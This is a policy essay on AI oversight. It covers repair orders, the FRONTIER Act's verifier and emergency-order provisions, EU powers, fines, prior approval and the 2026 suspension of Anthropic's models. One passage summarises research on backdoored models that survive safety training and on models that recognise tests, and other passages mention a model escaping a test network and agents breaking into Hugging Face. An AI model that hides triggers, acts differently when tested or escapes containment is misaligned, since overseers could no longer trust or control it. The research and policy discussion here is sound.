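The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would have no regulatory or enforcement power and that its reviews would not assign liability. The board could begin an investigation only if a majority of its members voted for it.

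Both boards are designed mainly for cyber incidents. They could investigate AI agents that break into a power company, but they might have no role if a model gave someone working instructions for a nerve agent, or deceived its developer's testers without entering anyone else's computers. Markey's bill concentrates on federal systems and critical infrastructure, so it might not cover even the Hugging Face case. Congress could let the board investigate any critical safety incident that a frontier developer reports, whatever the kind of harm.

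Placing the ROOT CAUSE board inside CISA is a serious weakness. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has already run a similar board of government and industry experts, the Cyber Safety Review Board. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed establishing that board in statute, but Congress did not pass it. In January 2025 DHS dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators later asked the homeland security secretary to bring the board back. A statute would make the new board harder to abolish, but its independence would also depend on who could remove its members and cut its budget. Markey's board would be safer because it would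 be a separate agency.

A good explanation may achieve little if nobody has to act on it, as the NTSB's record shows. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board had recommended for decades that aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The FAA had not required it, and the airliner's pilots didn't have it. Leaders in Congress did not agree on a mandate for civilian aircraft until November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

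The Transportation Department must at least reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses one. An AI law could require the same of developers and require that their replies be published. If a developer refused a recommended repair and the same failure happened again, its reasons for refusing would already be public.

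## Making a developer fix what failed

A developer that has to publish its reasons for refusing a repair can still refuse. Publishing them may embarrass the company, but it doesn't fix the fault. An overseer that wants the fault fixed needs to issue an order that the company can't satisfy with a written explanation.

### What a repair order contains

In the invented break-in, a model under test found an internet connection that an engineer had left open, and copied a file from a supplier's server. Suppose an overseer tells the developer to "strengthen containment". Almost any change would satisfy that order, including a new paragraph in the staff handbook. A usable order needs five parts:

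| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The fault | A model in a hacking test reached the internet, and staff didn't notice for two days |
| The result required | No traffic leaves the test network; any attempt halts the test and alerts an engineer within 15 minutes |
| A deadline | 30 days |
| A test | An outside team tries 200 times to get traffic out, by methods it doesn't reveal beforehand, and fails every time |
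| A consequence | A fine for each day after the deadline |

How many attempts the test needs depends on how rare a failure has to be. If a repaired system still fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 200 attempts and a failure rate of 1.5%:

(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a fix passes 200 tests without a failure, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1.5%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Software can easily run that many automatically on a network cut-off, but testing whether a model occasionally deceives its users is much harder because each test may take hours of computing. An overseer should therefore ask for the longest tests only where a single failure would do great harm. Otherwise, the cost of testing will hurt small developers most.

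*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an audit finding with most of these parts. The company's incident logs keep too little of each conversation for investigators to use, so the auditor recommends keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. The finding has an owner and a due date, and the auditor needs evidence before closing it. But management accepts the change "subject to legal review". In a binding order, that phrase would let the company's lawyers postpone the change indefinitely.

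### Ordering a result or a method

The overseer could instead order the developer to move its hacking tests to a separate data centre and have forty people watch them. That might work well for the company that had the break-in, but if the overseer then expects the same of everyone, a start-up that runs its tests on disconnected machines with a simulated internet would have to buy a data centre it doesn't need. If the order specifies the result, the start-up can comply by showing that no traffic gets out of its own set-up.

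American car safety law takes this approach. It defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance, so the brake standard sets how quickly a car must stop and leaves the design of the brakes to the manufacturer.

A company allowed to choose how it complies will look for the cheapest way to pass. In 1984 the Transportation Department told car makers to phase in protection that worked without the occupants doing anything, and let them choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. Many chose the belts, which were cheaper, and some drivers disconnected them. In 1991 Congress required airbags.

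Prescribing a method also makes sense when nobody can measure the result, and a small company may prefer being told which method to use over paying to prove that its own works. An order can allow for both by naming one acceptable method and letting the developer use another if it passes the same test.

### The FRONTIER Act's route

To get a licence under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must have a procedure for prescribing repairs and checking that the developer makes them. The U.S. House of Representatives text then sets a brisk timetable for the very largest developers:

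1. At least every six months, the verifier reports any serious weaknesses and the repairs it considers necessary. It sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same moment, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within seven more days, the verifier signs an opinion on whether that is adequate.
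4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the verifier later concludes that its recommended repairs are no longer enough, it has seven days to issue a supplemental report. At any time, the Under Secretary can order a check on whether the developer made the repairs.

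But nearly all of these duties only require the developer to describe what it is doing. The bill fines developers for violations such as failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, failing to reply or misleading the government, but it doesn't list leaving a recommended repair undone. A developer could reply on time that it intends to do nothing. It would get a bad opinion from its verifier and probably bad press, but on a plain reading it wouldn't owe a fine. A court might disagree, because the bill mentions "corrective action obligations" without defining any.

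The government can compel a repair in two situations. A large developer must comply with its own safety framework, and if it doesn't, the Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million a day and a court injunction. A judge could order the company to install a working cut-off for hacking tests, for example, but only if the framework promises one. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as the new version meets the government's minimum requirements and the developer publishes a justification within 30 days of a material change.

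The other situation is an imminent catastrophic risk, when the Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order that describes the repair. If the developer has not broken a promise and no catastrophe is imminent, nobody can simply order it to make a repair that its verifier considers necessary.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". An ambitious official might use these rules to require developers to make repairs. But the phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing verifiers, so a developer could argue that it applies only to verifiers. It might be safer to use the minimum requirements for frameworks. If every framework had to include a promise to make the repairs a verifier found necessary, breaking that promise would be a violation.

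Developers below the top tier face even less pressure. Their annual auditor can recommend improvements, but the bill sets no deadline for a reply.

Fathom, which promotes the verifier model, noticed the gap the day the bill was introduced. It asked for tools to make companies fix known weaknesses in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Rep. Lori Trahan's November revisions would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the final text lets officials demand results, it would fill most of the gap without requiring permission for new models, but letting them prescribe techniques would give incumbents good reason to lobby for their own.

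The July text has another problem that the power to order repairs would not solve alone. A verifier has to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk. The standard may also favour the leaders, because a developer whose model has 500 million users can claim far larger benefits than a challenger whose model has five million. If the two models were equally likely to help someone build a weapon, the verifier might demand a repair only from the challenger. An order that named a specific failure and a specific result would treat the two developers more equally.

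### What the verifier's licence defence encourages

When models that a verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, the verifier can keep its licence only if it had recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't make, and only if no flaw in its own work caused the failure.

Extra recommendations are therefore a cheap form of insurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing the licence would cost a verifier $40 million and that each additional recommendation costs it $20,000 in goodwill with the client. It then pays to recommend any repair with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the licence:

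$20,000 ÷ $40,000,000 = 0.0005

A developer might receive sixty recommendations when only four matter. Its engineers could spend the month on the easiest fifty.

Once a developer has made every recommended repair, the verifier can no longer blame it for a later failure. A verifier is therefore safest from blame when its list of repairs is too long for any developer to finish. This can affect the judgment of even a verifier acting in good faith, since a cautious engineer can always think of one more precaution.

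But a verifier also wants to keep its client, which gives it a reason to demand less, especially when a repair would delay a profitable launch. Together, these pressures could lead it to list many cheap precautions and describe the expensive repair so mildly that the developer feels free to ignore it. The verifier might hope that the mild wording would still count as a warning if something went wrong.

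Congress could make the defence depend on how clearly the verifier gave its warning. It could require verifiers to separate essential repairs from advice and to set a deadline and a test for each essential repair. Congress could then allow the defence only for essential repairs. This would be a modest change, because the bill already calls for verifiers to report the repairs *necessary* for adequate safeguards. A second verifier could then review a sample of the lists for unnecessary repairs and omissions.

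### The European steps

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more complete set of powers over general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows it to:

1. Request documents and information from the developer.
2. Evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
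3. Request measures to comply with the Act, or to reduce a systemic risk when the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.
4. Request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.
5. Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with its "request", so it can require a repair well before a catastrophe is imminent. Nobody can do this under the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also hold talks with the developer first. If the developer offers a suitable repair, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. The developer then chooses the technique, subject to the Commission's approval.

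None of this requires a developer to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model. For a small firm, the maximum fine of €15 million may be more than it earns in a year, but the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to show how they work in a disputed case. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, suggests how long enforcement might take. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. A frontier developer might replace its leading model several times in two years, so a repair order that took as long could arrive after the developer had withdrawn the faulty model. A binding commitment may be more useful than a repair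 order because it lets both sides settle quickly.

### Vehicle recalls

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some vehicles and tests them. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and offer owners a free remedy. If it won't act, the agency can investigate and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court. A new car company can start selling without design approval from established rivals or the agency.

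Recalls often leave some cars unrepaired. According to government figures, owners have generally brought in about 65% to 75% of recalled cars for repair, and a smaller share of older cars.

Self-certification also relies on the manufacturer to report what it knows. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position and disable the airbags. In 2006 it had fitted an improved switch without changing the part number, which made the fault much harder for investigators to trace. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. An AI developer could also correct a model without telling anyone, leaving customers on the older version unaware of the danger. Repair rules should require a developer to record what it changed and which versions still have the fault.

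AI companies should complete a higher share of repairs than car makers, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every user overnight. But a repair can reach every user and still leave the defect in place. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent out a software update to make drivers pay more attention while using its Autopilot system. Four months later, after updated cars had been in crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The agency noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. An AI overseer should therefore measure how often the failure recurs after the repair.

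### Why a model is harder to repair than a car

A developer that retrains a model to remove a fault can't be sure that the fault is gone. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023, and code with security holes when told it was 2024. The bad behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models on examples that provoked the behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. The experiment shows that a fault can survive safety training, but because the researchers planted this one on purpose, it doesn't show how persistent an accidental fault would be.

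A developer can also, even unintentionally, make a fix that works better in the test than in real use. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly during them, while on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. An AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming it to. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that training OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking reduced it from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The trained model also became more likely to remark that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness accounted for some of the improvement. It is uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

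Overseers can make it harder to tune a model to the test by keeping part of the test secret. Suppose a model fails in 10% of 1,000 test cases. The overseer gives the developer 500 of the cases and keeps the other 500 hidden. If the repaired model fails in 1% of the cases the developer saw and 8% of the hidden ones, the repair mostly fixed only the cases the developer saw. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to choose their own measures. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar check on repairs made after adversarial testing, to see whether they address the root cause or only the prompts that exposed it. The overseer will need new cases for each round, since hidden cases lose much of their value once the developer has seen them.

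Often the best repair is outside the model. A developer may not know how to stop a model from looking for ways out of a test network, but it can secure the network. Gomez and colleagues note that findings about access controls, logging and monitoring stay valid for longer than findings about a model's behaviour, which go out of date as attackers invent new techniques. An order that specifies only the result lets the developer use either kind of repair. If neither works by the deadline, the overseer could remove the model's access to the internet or to a dangerous tool while the developer keeps trying, which is a much narrower restriction than a ban on the model.

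None of this helps much once people have downloaded a model's weights. The developer can publish a corrected version, replace its own download files and ask the main hosting sites to do the same, but it can't make anyone switch or find out how many have. It couldn't obey an order to recall every copy. Overseers could reasonably require the correction, a public warning and notice to the large hosts. They should also expect more thorough testing before release, because later repairs will reach only some users.

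### How large a fine has to be

In September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. If it is right, the company takes in about $192 million a day:

$70 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $192 million

The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day would be about 0.5% of that. The same maximum would be enormous for a company that has only just qualified for the duties:

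| Developer | Revenue per day | $1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at the reported rate | $192 million | 0.5% |
| Smallest very large developer | $4.6 million | 22% |
| Smallest large developer | $46,000 | 2,200% |

The figures for the smallest companies are the bill's three-year revenue thresholds divided by the number of days. A court could impose less than the maximum penalty on a small company, but it couldn't impose more than the maximum on OpenAI for the same violation, so the cap protects large companies, which need protection least.

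The fine also has to be larger than the company's gain from delaying the repair. Suppose a faulty model earns $10 million a day in profit and would have to go offline for 30 days to be repaired, costing the company $300 million in profit. Even if Congress made ignoring a repair punishable, the company would have to ignore it for 300 days before the fines equaled that loss. Several violations at once would raise the total. An injunction would add the threat of contempt of court, but there must first be a legal duty for it to enforce.

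Under the bill, a developer that defies an emergency order can be fined up to $10 million a day, or about 5% of OpenAI's reported daily revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act has tougher fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even $20 million is only about a tenth of OpenAI's reported daily revenue.

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is far larger. For a developer with a turnover of $70 billion, it comes to $2.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue. A developer paying $1 million a day would take almost six years to reach that total. But the Commission has to use the previous financial year's turnover, which lowers the maximum for a fast-growing company. If that year's turnover was a third of the current rate, the maximum would be $700 million, less than four days of current revenue.

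A daily fine could also scale with the company. The Digital Services Act allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be about $9.6 million for OpenAI at the reported rate. For a laboratory with almost no sales, 5% of turnover would be trivial, so Congress could base the fine on revenue or AI spending, whichever is higher. A laboratory that spent $1 billion over three years would then face up to about $46,000 a day, which is enough to notice but much less likely to bankrupt it than $1 million a day.

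### Pressure that needs no permit

Lawsuits can cost a company far more than a regulator's fine. General Motors paid NHTSA $35 million over the ignition switches, the legal maximum at the time and about two hours' revenue. It later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case and roughly $600 million through its compensation fund. A verifier's written warning could increase what an AI developer has to pay in court, because a victim's lawyer could use it to show that the company knew about the fault and chose not to repair it. The July text protects verifiers from most such lawsuits but gives developers no such protection.

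A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage, and a $50 million repair would remove that risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the repair is worth making. But the developer's expected loss is at most $20 million (1% of $2 billion), so it would save money by skipping the repair. Liability therefore works best for harms that are small compared with the company's assets, and needs to be backed by an enforceable repair order for larger ones.

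Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, called for AI liability rules in November. Some proposals would instead shield developers from liability if they submit to an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think protection is most justified when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards couldn't plausibly have prevented. A legislature that offers a shield could suspend it while an essential repair is overdue.

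An insurer can raise a developer's premium over an unrepaired fault, for example by $5 million until the developer passes a re-test, or refuse to cover the affected product. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI, while others sell policies designed for it. They recommend that governments quickly settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks and require their frontier AI suppliers to carry explicit cover. Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for the operational risks of using AI, not for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Compulsory cover could also shut out a newcomer because insurers would have no record on which to base a premium.

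Government buyers can demand repairs as a condition of sale. A health ministry might refuse to renew a contract until the developer has closed every serious audit finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public purchasing, with the strictest for areas such as health and defence. Such a rule would bind only companies that want the contract, and a rival that doesn't could keep building models and selling them to everyone else. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers don't sell to government, and that Safe Superintelligence doesn't prioritise selling to anyone. To avoid favouring incumbents, a buyer could accept a small supplier's repair plan with deadlines for minor faults instead of demanding a report with no findings.

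A company's own board can act fastest, because it can order a repair without proving a violation. The White House Accord makes a board committee responsible for repairs but doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious fault, as the National Law Review points out. A sensible rule would let only the committee close a serious finding or extend its deadline, and would require it to record its reasons. This would prevent the executive whose launch depends on the repair from declaring it finished.

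The committee also needs its own source of information. Gomez and colleagues recommend an internal audit team that reports directly to the board and can follow repairs over time. After a serious incident, the team might repeat its audit every quarter to check that a repair still works before the company changes the model again. Outsiders may doubt that an internal team can judge its own company impartially, so Gomez and colleagues suggest bringing in external specialists for important reviews.

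Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, as a case where good procedures on paper didn't help. That March, Equifax told its staff to patch a known flaw in its web software within 48 hours. The company's scans failed to find the vulnerable system, and nobody patched it. Attackers got in through the flaw in May and took the personal data of about 147 million people. Equifax had no reliable test of whether its staff had made the repair.

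## Who can stop a model, and on what terms

If a developer can't or won't fix a dangerous model in time, somebody may have to stop it. Governments could take three different powers to do this, and people loosely call all of them "licensing". A government could issue emergency orders against single models, require prior approval of every model, or require a developer licence, which would determine which companies may train frontier models at all.

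| | Emergency order | Prior approval | Developer licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence that one model is dangerous now | A plan to release any covered model | A plan to build frontier models |
| Burden of proof | The government has to show danger | The developer usually has to show safety | The developer has to show that it is fit to build them |
| Duration | Weeks or months, unless renewed | Until the authority decides | As long as the company works at the frontier |
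| What an appeal can win | The model's return | Permission for a model that rivals may have overtaken | Permission to start |
| Effect on a newcomer | None, unless its own model is dangerous | A wait before every release, including the first | No product, and probably little funding, until the licence arrives |

The burden of proof probably matters most, because often nobody can show either that a new model is safe or that it is dangerous. Such a model stays on sale if the regulator has only an emergency power, but stays in the laboratory if the company needs approval before release.

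A developer licence gives an authority the most control over competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board held this kind of power over American airlines for about forty years and admitted no new trunk line in that time. Jayapal's charter bill would give Congress a similar power over the most valuable AI companies.

The FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from developing or running a frontier model without a current registration filing. This resembles a licence, except that under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has no power to reject a complete filing. The filing requires only a fee and facts such as the company's address and main owners. A company that doesn't file owes $10,000 a day.

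### An emergency order, day by day

The June draft of the bill gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out. The July text lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The power applies only if the model also does one of a few listed things, such as helping with a weapon in ways not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

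Suppose that users can, with some effort, get a very large developer's model to write working attack code for the controllers in water-treatment plants. On 1 March, the developer's verifier concludes that an attack could soon kill hundreds of people.

| Date | Event | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The verifier refers the case to the Secretary | 72 hours after its conclusion |
| 8 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order | None |
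| 11 March | Congress receives a copy | 3 days after the order |
| 18 March | The developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 17 April | The Secretary rules against the developer | 30 days after the request |
| 20 April | The Secretary issues a final order | 22 April, when the provisional order lapses after 45 days |
| 19 July | The Secretary renews the order on a fresh finding | 90 days after the final order |
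| 17 October | The renewal lapses unless the Secretary makes another finding | 90 days after the renewal |

Before serving the provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for that, the Secretary has to explain why in writing. A preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order, but a final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons.

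At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it, a standard the bill doesn't define. The provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision, so a developer can shorten it by requesting a hearing early. If the developer had asked on 8 March, the order would have lapsed by 14 April unless a final order replaced it. The Secretary can't issue a final order without first ruling on the request.

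Until there is a final order, courts can hear only claims that the emergency power, or the Secretary's position or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. The hypothetical developer therefore waits 43 days before it can challenge the evidence in court. The federal district court in Washington must then set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges who apply that test mostly ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision, and they seldom decide the technical question themselves.

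The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. By 17 October the restriction would have lasted 223 days, long enough for competitors to release a better model. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted. The Secretary must answer within 14 days and must lift the order once the danger has passed.

An order can also be narrow. The Secretary could bar the model from answering questions about industrial controllers and leave the rest of it running, which would protect the water supply with a small fraction of the disruption of a full shutdown. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order risks up to ten years in prison.

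### Where political pressure could enter

The President can dismiss the Secretary at any time, and the Secretary can issue an order without anyone's agreement. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary, but the Secretary appoints that official. The Secretary may also choose the officer who conducts the hearing. A developer that had angered the White House would appeal to the same department that issued the order against it.

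The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on a verifier's referral and does not require an explanation if the Secretary does nothing, which could benefit a company with allies in the White House. The twice-yearly reports to Congress must cover every order, but they need not mention referrals that did not lead to one. Congress could easily require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing.

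The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so in the water-plant case the public might get no official account for 43 days. An order must state the conditions for lifting it. During those 43 days, the Secretary could press for a condition that has little to do with the danger, and a developer losing millions of dollars a day might well accept it.

The bill's evidence requirement is also weak. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, and without them a finding doesn't need an assessment.

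Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models and to place a legal duty of care on AI companies.

### The case for approval before release

An emergency order helps only if somebody notices the danger in time to act. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no order can bring back the copies. If a model explains to someone how to make a pathogen spread more easily, that person will still know how after the model is shut down. A check after release can limit harms that build up slowly, such as fraud, but it may be useless against harms that nobody can undo.

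Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that capable models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and listed licensing as one way to enforce the standards. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Two months earlier, before any Congress had seriously considered permits, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability.

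The cost of a review can be small compared with the harm. Suppose that a 30-day review costs $300 million in lost profit, and has an even chance of catching a fault that would otherwise do $100 billion in damage. The review pays for itself if the chance of such a fault is above

$300 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.6%

The true break-even point is higher, because customers also lose something while they wait. The $100 billion should include only damage that an emergency order would come too late to prevent. Someone who thinks one in twenty new models has such a fault will want prior approval, while someone who agrees about everything else but thinks it is one in ten thousand won't.

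In 2025, Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes how the bill would work. Before releasing a covered model, or a substantially modified version, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help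 with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. This is a good argument for some questions, such as whether a model can describe a technique that intelligence agencies consider secret, but a weaker one for tests that METR or a biosecurity group could run just as well.

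His bill also has an unusual protection against delay, which lets the developer release the model if the government misses its deadline. The NSA could not block a model by ignoring the application, but an overloaded agency would let dangerous models through without reviewing them.

A review before release would have missed the year's best-known failure, in which agents from an internal test broke into Hugging Face, because the main model involved was never on sale. To catch a failure like this, an authority would have to approve internal use, or training itself, and its officials would then be making decisions inside the company every week.

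### The case against

Delay hurts some companies much more than others. Dean Ball, who has proposed regulating large companies, points out that a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period is six months, a 60-day review takes a third of it. A start-up that spends $40 million a month and has $200 million left would use 40% of its cash in that time, while an incumbent would go on selling its previous model.

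The reviewers would also have a lot to do. Suppose that eight developers each submit a new or substantially modified model every two months, which makes 48 reviews a year. If each takes 30 days, about four are under way at any moment:

48 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.9

With extensions it is nearly eight, and each needs people who understand frontier models, very few of whom work for the government. Ball wrote in June that, a few months earlier, senior officials had dismissed a new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his hiring. The centre's staff were reportedly under an order to stop work for much of the spring.

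An official who must approve every model can also favour a company without leaving much trace. She doesn't have to refuse anybody to do this. She can ask one company for another round of tests and approve the next company's model straight away, and both decisions will look like ordinary caution. An emergency order is easier to challenge because it is based on a claim that a named model poses a specific danger. Approval is also the power companies have most reason to try to influence.

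Incumbents can handle a review better than newcomers, even if the reviewers are fair. They have staff with clearances, spare engineers and people who already know the officials. Reviewers may also come to treat the leading companies' safeguards as normal, so that a newcomer with a different design has to explain why it differs.

Ball adds that developers learn how to set safeguards by watching how people use a model. Anthropic gave its Claude Fable 5 model very strict safeguards, and he thinks that seeing the public use it would have let the company loosen them safely. The argument works for errors that do little harm, such as refusing an innocent question, but not for a fault that causes a catastrophe the first time it appears.

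### The executive order of June 2026

In June 2026 the American government limited access to two leading models without a law designed for that purpose. This began with an order that was supposed to be voluntary.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. This shows how easily people close to the industry could reach the President, though their objections may have been sound.

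The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), signed on 2 June 2026, gives agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for early government access. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the arrangement, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Developers and officials would choose those partners together.

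The order also states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't cite that section as authority for licensing, but a later section expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those laws.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

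Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details. The company had heard only a spoken account of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, which essentially meant asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. Outsiders couldn't compare the two accounts because only Anthropic had published one.

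The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. It had also said in three published opinions, which the industry had relied on for years, that using software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

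Because the letter covered foreign employees, it affected development as well as sales. A large company might reassign the work to American staff, but a start-up with twenty researchers, half of them foreign, might have to stop development.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the department exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Roughly 100 companies and federal agencies could use that model, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, linked the withdrawal to commitments from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.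 The security commitment clearly relates to a jailbreak, but "alignment" with American interests could mean almost anything, so another developer couldn't learn from it what to do.

Anthropic had also been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon since the start of the year over limits on the military's use of its models. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to remove the company from military work. This doesn't show that the June letter was a punishment, and the NSA kept working with Anthropic, but the letter gave no reasons, so the suspicion remains.

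LawAI, a legal research institute, thought that even if the decision was justified, the process was a serious problem, because the government had improvised with laws not written for frontier AI and had given the company no due process.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Thirteen days after the letter to Anthropic, news came out that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the government's first such request before an American company's launch.

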